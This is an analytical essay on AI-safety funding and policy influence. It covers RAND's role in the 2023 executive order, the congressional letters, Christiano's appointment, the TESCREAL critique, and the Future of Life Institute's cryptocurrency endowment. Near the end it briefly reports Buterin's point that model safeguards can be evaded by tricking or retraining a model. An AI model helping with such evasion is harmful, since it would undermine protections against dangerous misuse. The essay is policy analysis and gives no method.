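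Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. If all six recommendations in his testimony did end up in the order, RAND's advice was probably influential, though the White House may have heard the same ideas from others. The testimony was public, which weakens any charge of concealment.

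The unnamed researcher complained that RAND had proposed key provisions when it should have helped the administration carry out its own priorities, and Liberty Nation repeated the complaint. The researcher's anonymity matters less here because this is an opinion about what think tanks should do. But proposing policy is a large part of their job, and a rule against it would silence most think tanks. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, made roughly this point when he said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. His answer does not address the harder question of whether Open Philanthropy's interests affected which risks RAND chose to study. Critics thought they had, at the expense of problems such as racial bias and copyright infringement.

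Cruz also alleged regulatory capture, claiming that the order protected established AI companies with ties to RAND. The reporting duty is poor evidence for this, since its threshold meant that only developers of the largest models had to report. The duty was also much lighter than the licenses that Raji had criticized. Cruz misstated two of the ties he listed. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, when Moskovitz and Tuna fund it, and he described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after Matheny had left.

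Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role, name everyone who had worked on the order, and identify staff paid by another organization. These were reasonable questions, and full answers would settle much of the dispute. President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### The planned research award

The order also assigned work to the new US AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up inside NIST to test advanced models. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the institute would fund outside research. They were three Republicans (Frank Lucas, the chairman, with Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee), according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in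 NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). Matheny had testified before the committee in June 2023, according to its hearing record (House Science Committee, 2023).

The members criticized NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competitive process for its planned grants. They also questioned the quality of research in the AI safety field. The complaint about process is valid regardless of who the recipient was. An open competition lets other researchers apply and makes the agency justify its choice, which is especially useful when one funder supports much of a small field.

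The letter is public, but the plan to fund RAND is less well documented. Politico reported that the lawmakers were particularly concerned about a partnership between NIST and RAND, and VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* repeated this. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that NIST did not say who would get the money. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher to US AI Safety Institute* still called it a "potential grant", and it remains unclear whether RAND received it.

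The signers were not trying to stop the institute. In February 2024, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren asked appropriators for an additional $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Congress provided up to $10 million the next month.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

VentureBeat reported in March that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and was known for his ties to effective altruism. Staff reportedly feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process, and the appointment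 was said to come directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

All of this came from "at least two sources with direct knowledge" who asked to remain anonymous. VentureBeat did not say whether these sources worked at NIST, and it did not say who had threatened to leave or how many. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not commented by publication. Ars Technica later called the objections "rumors" and the VentureBeat article "controversial", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Some staff were plausibly unhappy, but two anonymous sources are far from enough to support the word "revolt" in the headline.

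Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only outside expert VentureBeat quoted by name, saw merit on both sides. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work the order assigned on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but he also understood why NIST scientists were apprehensive. They were used to grounded measurement research, and the institute had to evaluate hypothetical risks for which no established methods existed. This is a better objection than Christiano's membership of a movement, because it concerns whether the institute could do its work to NIST's usual standard.

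Raimondo went ahead, and in April the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety, along with four other members of the leadership team. The official defense was that the appointees were the best in their fields. The Federalist's partisan critique, *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), called the appointment part of an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists and linked it to Moskovitz's spending on Biden's election. The spending may well have helped Moskovitz get a meeting with Biden, but that is not evidence that he had any part in choosing Christiano.

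Christiano's beliefs would count only as bias under the IPCC's rule, but he did have one conflict of interest. Like Matheny, he was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and the institute's job was to test models from companies like it. This was not among the objections VentureBeat reported. Anthropic later announced that he had left the trust in April 2024 to take the government job, which ended the formal tie.

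The institute outlasted the order that assigned its tasks. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026).

### Cruz's letter about GovAI

On 21 November 2024, Cruz then wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that studies AI policy, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) described the letter as a request for a Justice Department investigation, but in the letter itself (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) Cruz asked for documents to assist his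 own investigation.

Cruz's argument had two parts. The first, that GovAI engaged in political activity, was fairly strong. GovAI had commented on federal policy proposals, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied policymakers in Washington. Cruz took much of this from GovAI's own annual report. GovAI was also about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. FARA defines political activity broadly enough to cover most of these activities. Cruz also anticipated the defense that GovAI is a research body, arguing that the exemption for scholarly work covers only those who do nothing else.

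Cruz also had to show that GovAI was acting for a foreign principal. The statute, as he quoted it, defines an agent as someone who acts on a foreign principal's orders or requests or under its control, or whose work such a principal directs or largely finances. Cruz showed that GovAI was based in Britain, that most of its directors were foreign citizens, and that it worked with the British institute. He offered no evidence that the British government directed or paid for its lobbying, and he did not discuss who funded GovAI. He also called GovAI a foreign "principal" and concluded that it should register, although the duty to register falls on the agent. The argument works better if the agent is GovAI's American branch, which Cruz described as a shell with a virtual office, and the principal is its British parent. But the violation would then be a nonprofit's failure to register as its own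 representative, rather than covert influence by European governments.

GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Coulter's *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy* (2024). Cruz had asked for the documents by 12 December. The Justice Department had not said whether it would respond when FedScoop published *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* early that month.

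### Ethics rules

Neither the House members nor Cruz reported finding that anyone had broken an ethics rule. Their letters requested information, and such a request can be justified even if it turns up nothing.

The most detailed records, which came out later, cover Matheny's time in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law used for many of the Horizon placements, to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. The Washington Examiner, which obtained the records through the Freedom of Information Act, noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic around the time the two men joined the administration.

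Matheny hired from the think tank he had founded, so it is fair to ask how he chose. The payment arrangement is less troubling than Horizon's, because Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan said that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in the arrangement, but not that any ethics official had found a violation.

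## The TESCREAL critique and the charge of ideological capture

In April 2024, the month Paul Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal First Monday. Their objection to effective altruists in AI was much broader than the one VentureBeat had attributed to NIST's staff. They argued that seven related ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle, drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do practically any intellectual task. They argued that the same ideologies also drive the warnings that AGI could kill everyone.

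The TESCREAL critique is a charge of ideological capture, the claim that a shared worldview has taken over a whole field. The evidence for it has to come from what people wrote, whom they worked with and what they did next.

### What Gebru and Torres argue

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, and Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describe the seven ideologies in roughly these terms:

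| Ideology | Main idea | Origin or leading figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | Technology should extend human bodies, minds and lifespans | Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, popularized the term in 1957 |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become new kinds of minds | A community of the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will surpass human intelligence, and people should help this happen | Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for it in 2000 |
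| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with technology | The computer scientist Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky founded its main forum, LessWrong, in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | Arose alongside rationalism |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Grew out of effective altruism |

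Gebru and Torres trace all seven TESCREAL ideologies back to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes their account as two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they considered desirable to have children and tried to prevent people they considered unfit from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter human traits within one generation. Transhumanism links the two waves because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it and the other six ideologies are closely tied to it.

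Gebru and Torres also claim that the old prejudices survived. They quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, whom they associate with scientific racism, and a preoccupation with IQ.

Their list of rich sympathizers includes Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, as well as the AI safety donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. They estimate that these current and former billionaires have together contributed tens of billions of dollars. AI safety grants can account for only a small part of that, so most of it is presumably investment in companies.

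One set of beliefs could produce both the builders of AGI and the people who warn against it. Someone who expects a superhuman AI to arrive soon, and thinks it will bring either paradise or extinction depending on whether its goals match ours, has a reason to warn everyone. They also have a reason to build it first, if they trust themselves to be more careful than their rivals. The best evidence for this is that Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky, who now wants AI development to stop, with having been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service.

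Gebru and Torres ask researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Their argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. **Historical.** Transhumanism came out of twentieth-century eugenics, and the other six ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism.
2. **Sociological.** The seven share members, funders and a vision of the future, and discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among their followers.
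3. **Sociological.** These ideologies drive the race to AGI, which already harms marginalized groups, and the language of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for that harm.
4. **Technical.** Nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system that has no defined use.
5. **Normative.** Developers should not build systems that they cannot test and that harm marginalized groups.
6. **Conclusion.** Researchers should give up on AGI and build systems with a well-defined scope.

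The conclusion depends only on the claims about testing and harm, so a reader could reject the paper's entire history of eugenics and still accept the conclusion. The history is meant to explain why people pursue AGI despite the damage, and to make readers distrust promises that AGI will benefit everyone.

The point about testing is a good one. A company that sells software for transcribing doctors' dictation can list the accents, drugs and background noises it must handle, measure the error rate and decide whether it is low enough. A company that sells a chatbot meant for any purpose has no such list, though it can still test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, which was part of the US AI Safety Institute's work. Passing those tests is little evidence of how the chatbot will perform in uses that nobody thought to test.

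But much of this critique doesn't fit outside experts well. The complaint about the language of safety, which Jaiswal quotes, concerns "companies working toward" AGI that call themselves safety organizations. A university professor who wants those companies to slow down is not using safety as cover for a product. To extend the charge to the professor, critics have to claim that the professor's warnings help the companies anyway, for instance by drawing attention away from present harms.

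### Whether the seven belong together

Brennan is a rationalist writer and published the reply in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, so Brennan was defending their own community. Torres embraced transhumanism after leaving evangelical Christianity and now describes themself as an "ardent apostate" from the movement. Neither writer is a detached observer, although they have no financial conflict of interest by the standards of medicine.

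Brennan concedes that the TESCREAL concept explains something. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be to blame for deaths among the sick and starving. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both take elections and free speech for granted.

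The objection is that Torres infers a single creed from shared assumptions and treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding the rest. According to Brennan, many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space.

A senator who knows only that a witness belongs to the TESCREAL bundle can't predict which way the testimony will lean. The witness might ask for a worldwide halt, as Yudkowsky does, or for no regulation at all, as Andreessen does. Knowing that the witness owns shares in an AI company, or depends on one foundation for a salary, would at least suggest a direction. TESCREAL is therefore a poor basis for discounting advice, even if it is a reasonable description of Silicon Valley's intellectual background.

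Torres's answer to this, given to Religion News Service, is that "family disputes can be vicious" but the family members agree on almost everything else. Torres applies this even to effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development that began partly as a way to mock effective altruism. Torres thinks the two camps disagree about timing but share the goal of a civilization that spans many galaxies. They may share that long-term hope, but legislators mostly have to decide whether the technology should be built now or later. The TESCREAL grouping is also difficult to disprove if it can include a movement that began partly to mock one of its members.

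James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL concept from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is friendly to transhumanism. He and Sennesh argued that the concept groups philosophies with incompatible tenets and resembles older theories about a cabal of elites. They want the left to develop its own futurism, which could correct these philosophies' faults. They were still making the objection in late 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*

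The point about incompatible tenets is similar to Brennan's, but "conspiracy theory" seems unfair. A conspiracy requires people who secretly agree on a plan. Gebru and Torres worked largely from published writings, and they accept that many people who work on AI don't realize how close they are to these ideas. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, similarly cautions that not everyone associated with an ideology holds all of its views.

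If the claim is about ideologies and not individuals, it can't show that any particular outside expert is captive to them. A critic would need separate evidence about that person. Brennan's claim that many AI risk researchers do not hold transhumanist or longtermist views is plausible, but neither side offers a survey of how many do.

The history of the worry offers some support for Brennan. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. He reasoned that a machine able to transcend its designers' limitations might escape their control. This was almost half a century before LessWrong existed or anyone called themselves an effective altruist. Huxley had popularized the word "transhumanism" three years earlier, but a person can accept or reject Wiener's argument without wanting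 to enhance anyone or having any view on colonizing space.

### Origins and truth

Even if the genealogy is entirely correct, it doesn't establish whether advanced AI is dangerous. Galton, who began the first wave of eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Researchers who look for racial bias in algorithms routinely use correlation, and few people think its origin discredits their results.

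If a questionable ancestry refuted a view, it would refute the TESCREAL critique as well as the views it targets. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' talk of millenarian faith to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century.

Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread in these communities now, which is a better argument than ancestry alone because it can be checked. Their quotations show that some prominent people have said ugly things, but to show that the attitudes are widespread, they would need something closer to a sample, ideally with a comparison to computer scientists outside the bundle.

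Where a belief came from also matters when the argument for it rests on authority. If a thousand people believe AI could cause extinction because they all read the same few blogs, their agreement adds little to the blogs' arguments. A similar problem arises when several endorsers share a funder.

Torres's most serious moral objection is that longtermists might justify almost any sacrifice of living people if it slightly reduced the risk of an extinction that would prevent trillions of future lives. Brennan replies that philosophers discuss such conclusions in order to avoid them, and that people in these communities commonly refuse to follow an argument all the way, which they call "getting off the crazy train". Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to do this. That weakens the defense, although Torres offers little evidence that anyone has acted on the extreme conclusions.

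Brennan's other answer is that the dispute about priorities is mostly factual. Rough arithmetic supports this if the risk is large. With 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, an emergency even for someone who gives future generations no weight. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, and its priority would then depend on how much weight one gives to the trillions of possible future people. As Brennan points out, people who reorganize their lives around AI risk generally think it is large and close. The main question is then whether they are right about the risk, which cannot be settled by studying their ideology.

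Brennan is not consistent about this, however. Near the end, they write that Torres's disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. They also spend several paragraphs on Torres's calls to slow or stop technological innovation, and on what that would mean for premature babies and people who need ventilators. This is a fair challenge to Torres's politics, but Torres could be wrong about economic growth and still be right about AI companies.

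The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres has criticized Yudkowsky for backing a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build advanced AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan asks how anyone could enforce Torres's moratorium without a similar threat.

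### The epistemic culture of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a second paper from that April, makes a more modest version of the charge. In it, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Particle physicists and molecular biologists have different ones, and having one is not a fault.

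Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe this one community in detail, and chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. They first traced how three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) brought several groups together, then looked at four ways the combined community develops ideas and passes them on.

- **Online community-building**, which covers career advice and web forums.
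- **AI forecasting**, in which people estimate when AI will reach certain abilities.
- **Research papers** on AI safety.
- **Prize competitions** on questions that matter to the community.

These could reinforce one another. A funder who sponsors a prize chooses the question and usually the judges. Career advisers send people who find the answer convincing into research jobs, where they write the papers that the next cohort reads. This is the same selection effect, applied to a whole field instead of a single grant.

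A talk announcement from CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, gives two main conclusions. The first is that members of the community have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organizations, which guarantees them a continuing voice in debates about AI. The Horizon fellows in Congress are a fair example. The second is that the community's culture "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand the culture to evaluate those claims.

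This kind of study can show how a belief spreads, but not that the belief is false or that the community is more closed than others. Economists also have their own conferences, prizes and career ladders, and many of them work in government. To establish capture, researchers would want to compare fields or find out what happens to insiders who dissent. Forecasts about AI abilities offer a rare direct test, because they eventually turn out right or wrong. If the community's forecasts were no more accurate than other people's, that would be a reason to trust its methods less.

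Gebru and Torres's paper and the Ahmed study also shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because they appeared in the same special issue, First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, believed that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). An issue with that title will naturally attract papers that find ideological influence. Both papers may be entirely right, but their agreement adds little evidence that they are.

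The critique has received some support from Transformer, even though Transformer depends on Coefficient Giving's money. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. Because of Transformer's funding, this criticism deserves more weight than the same one from an opponent.

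### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics share Gebru and Torres's view that fear of extinction crowds out other problems. Deborah Raji made the same complaint about the fellows in Congress. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, recommends an essay by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists overshadows more important conversations, such as those about whom AI systems include and exclude.

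The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, published in PNAS in 2025. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction.

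This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction uses it up. With so many participants, a large drop in concern about bias or job losses would probably have shown up. But an experiment like this mostly measures the immediate response to a few headlines, and years of coverage might affect people differently.

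A bigger limitation is that survey participants can be very concerned about both extinction and discrimination without giving anything up, whereas a Senate committee has limited time for hearings. If it has time for ten hearings on AI and holds four on catastrophic risk, six are left for everything else. But a frightening subject might also persuade the chairman to hold fifteen hearings instead of ten. Four on catastrophe would then leave eleven for other harms, more than there would have been without the alarm. We can't learn from the survey which of these happens.

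Researchers could find out by counting hearings, bills and staff hours before and after the warnings of 2023, and comparing AI with other areas of technology policy. Privately funded fellows complicate the count, because a fellow whose salary comes from Horizon adds working hours to a Senate office without necessarily reducing the time an aide spends on discrimination. The fellow and the aide do compete for the senator's attention, which is scarcer than staff time.

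Another version of the claim is about companies. A company accused of releasing a biased product might prefer to talk about hypothetical superintelligence, because nobody can sue it over that. This could be true even if neither the public nor Congress loses interest in bias, so a survey of the public would not detect it. Better evidence would be what companies say when regulators or plaintiffs confront them over present harms.

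The distraction claim has not held up for public opinion, but it remains open for legislators and companies. Critics who use it against outside experts usually mean that legislators are being distracted, which nobody in this debate has measured.

### The debate in 2026

By May 2026, Torres had become an affiliate of the research organization Data & Society and was about to publish an encyclopedia entry linking the bundle to every leading AI company. Torres described Anthropic as "essentially an EA company". The term had also appeared in a documentary film, *Ghost in the Machine*. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. He also blamed Gebru and Torres for the lack of serious academic engagement, because in his view they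 use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them.

Torres answered that the concept is still fairly new and increasingly used. They added that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a dangerous and often racist movement is a good reason to be upset. This doesn't really answer Lazar's complaint about history, because a term can become popular without being accurate, and its popularity doesn't show whether the missing strands of AI research are important.

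Torres calls TESCREAL a secular religion in which immortality replaces salvation and AI catastrophe replaces the last judgment. People whom Torres opposes have also taken up religious language. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen wrote that preachers of an "apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness, and Yudkowsky and most other AI safety advocates condemned the attack. Andreessen, who is on Gebru and Torres's list of TESCREAL billionaires, was making a similar charge against another part of the bundle, as did the right's political campaign against effective altruism.

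Brennan's position has also shifted a little. They told Religion News Service that rationalists and effective altruists often dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar to his, just as Lutherans most dislike a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan still thought the disagreement was important. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone. Brennan has friends at Anthropic, knows other people who consider the company part of the problem, and regularly goes to parties where about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

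## The Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency endowment

Gebru and Torres list shared funders among the ties that connect the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, is a poor example of this because its largest donor publicly disagrees with its strategy. FLI is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research. Max Tegmark is its president, and it had only around two dozen employees in early 2024.

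### How the tokens became a fund

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a "memecoin" named after a Japanese dog breed, sent half of its supply to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They did it as a marketing stunt, so they could say he owned half the coins, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. The coins' paper value soon passed $1 billion. Buterin expected the bubble to burst, so he exchanged some for Ethereum's own currency, which he gave to various causes. He then split the rest equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, an Indian medical relief effort, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*.

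The coins' paper values were unreliable because selling a large amount of a thinly traded coin lowers its price. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) valued the Indian gift, which included some other memecoins, at $1.2 billion. FLI valued its own half at $665.8 million.

The coins eventually raised around $500 million, but accounts differ on who received it. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) attributes the sum to FLI and CryptoRelief together, while Bitcoinist and CryptoPotato, summarizing the same statement by Buterin, attribute all of it to FLI. The tax filings summarized in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* settle the matter in favor of FLI alone. For 2021 FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions, nearly all of it Buterin's gift at its value on receipt, and a loss of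 $123.6 million on assets it sold. If the whole loss was on the coins, they were worth

$665.8 million − $123.6 million = $542.2 million.

FLI ended that year with net assets of $537.1 million. Half of $500 million would not have been enough to produce that balance or pay for the $372.7 million in grants FLI made in 2022.

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year-end |
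| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $0.5M | $0.5M | $2.4M |
| 2021 | $670.5M | $16.1M | $537.1M |
| 2022 | $0.02M | $379.0M | $11.6M |
| 2023 | $4.9M | $16.3M | $1.2M |
| 2024 | $21.1M | $17.4M | $5.1M |
| 2025 | $45.2M | $46.2M | $4.3M |

The figures for 2025 come from the audited Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, and the rest from ProPublica.

### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. At most about $384 million of the fund was left at the end of that year, even counting everything FLI gave to other organizations during it.

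*The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) quotes FLI spokesperson Ben Cumming as saying that the "vast majority" of the cryptocurrency gift had gone to a donor-advised fund, from which FLI can recommend grants, and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets. Cumming called this a routine arrangement.

FLI had created two of the recipients. It gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings. The Future of Life Foundation planned to start three to five new organizations a year. Cause IQ, another site that compiles filings, lists the $25.0 million grant under 2022, the same year Lightcone received its money. The two grants make up about half of FLI's 2022 grants. Most of the other $185 million presumably went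 into the donor-advised fund.

Lightcone now funds FLI. It sent back $4.25 million and then $21.05 million, apparently in 2023 and 2024, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*. In 2025 it sent $45.2 million, and the auditors noted that one donor had supplied 99% of FLI's revenue. Taken alone, FLI's balance sheet for 2023 showed only $1.2 million.

Grants are FLI's largest expense, at $26.7 million in 2025, a fifteenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety that year. Some of FLI's grants have nothing to do with AI. Kindora lists grants including $1.5 million to an association for safe and ethical AI, $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risk, and $620,000 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war. Some other grants are harder to trace, such as $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with no stated purpose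 beyond supporting FLI's mission.

FLI spends much less on lobbying. It spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023, about 1% of its total spending. Cumming said that FLI's status as a 501(c)(3) charity limits its lobbying to $1 million a year. In the European Union, FLI reported €446,619 in advocacy spending for 2024, including staff salaries and payments to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. The two figures cover different years and may count different activities, so they aren't directly comparable.

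FLI seems to have had more success in Brussels. Its lobbyists helped get rules on general-purpose "foundation" models into the EU's AI Act, according to Bordelon, and FLI also claims in its *Annual Report 2024* (2026) that it helped shape the law. In the United States, FLI's main effort in 2024 was supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it.

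FLI's advertising has grown quickly. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025. According to *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), a newer campaign, "Protect What's Human", has an $8 million advertising budget and grew out of a New Orleans conference whose roughly 90 guests learned who else was attending only when they arrived. FLI's total spending in 2025 was well below the $80 million that Public First Action, a group active in the midterm elections, had raised by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

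### The 2024 criticism

Politico published Bordelon's report in March 2024, five months after his investigation of the Horizon fellows. He described a "previously unreported war chest" that put FLI on a par with the Brookings Institution and the foundation of the American Civil Liberties Union, both far better known. FLI had released the money slowly, but four groups that it funded were already advising the US AI Safety Institute, and several had key roles in Britain's plans for AI safety.

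The comparison with Brookings relied on the gift's original value. By 2024 much of that value was gone, unless FLI's investments had recovered strongly. A few hundred million dollars is still a large sum for an organization of FLI's size. The four groups advising the AI Safety Institute also share a funder, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among groups with separate funding.

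Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts that advanced AI threatens human existence, worried about FLI's influence on officials who don't understand the technology well. She also argued that licensing and limits on open-source models, both of which FLI favored, could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Deborah Raji made a similar argument about Open Philanthropy, though FLI says it takes no money from AI companies.

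Cumming denied that FLI was promoting rules that would benefit Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic, and said its "modest efforts" were tiny compared with the technology industry's campaign against regulation. He was clearly right about lobbying. The five largest technology companies spent more than 380 times as much on federal lobbying in 2022 as FLI did the following year, though not all of their lobbying concerned AI. But the comparison understates FLI's influence because lobbying totals leave out its grants and most of its publicity.

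The evidence that FLI concealed the gift is weak. FLI disclosed it in an EU transparency filing in 2023, valuing it at €603 million, and gave Bordelon its tax documents. But it did little to draw attention to the money, and tracing it requires combining the filings of at least three organizations. Even together, these don't name everyone who ultimately received money through the donor-advised fund.

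### Buterin's objection

On 13 March 2026 Buterin posted a statement on X to clarify his relationship with FLI. He had expected it to get only $10–25 million for the coins. He donated them because of a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, peace, and "pro-epistemics", meaning projects that help people find out what is true. In his view, FLI had since turned to cultural and political campaigning.

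Buterin shares FLI's concern about AI. In November 2023 he wrote that AI could become "the new apex species on the planet" and might end humanity. But he objects to FLI's method because he fears that coordinated political action with large pools of money will provoke a backlash, or solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile".

His example was biosecurity, where he wrote that FLI's main approach was to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can get around these safeguards by tricking or retraining a model. A movement that relies entirely on them may then conclude that governments should ban open-source AI, and may later back one trusted company to dominate the world and keep everyone else behind.

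FLI has already moved partway along this path by favoring limits on open-source models in 2024. The last step looks unlikely. FLI's annual report describes an index in which independent experts found significant deficiencies at all six AI companies they assessed, including Anthropic. An organization looking for one good company to back probably wouldn't publicize that result. Buterin also praised the FLI-supported "Pro-human AI declaration", which warns against AI concentrating power.

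His criticism deserves some extra weight because he agrees with FLI about the danger. It also reflects his preference for protecting people through defensive technology, and he has put about $40 million into secure hardware and related systems.

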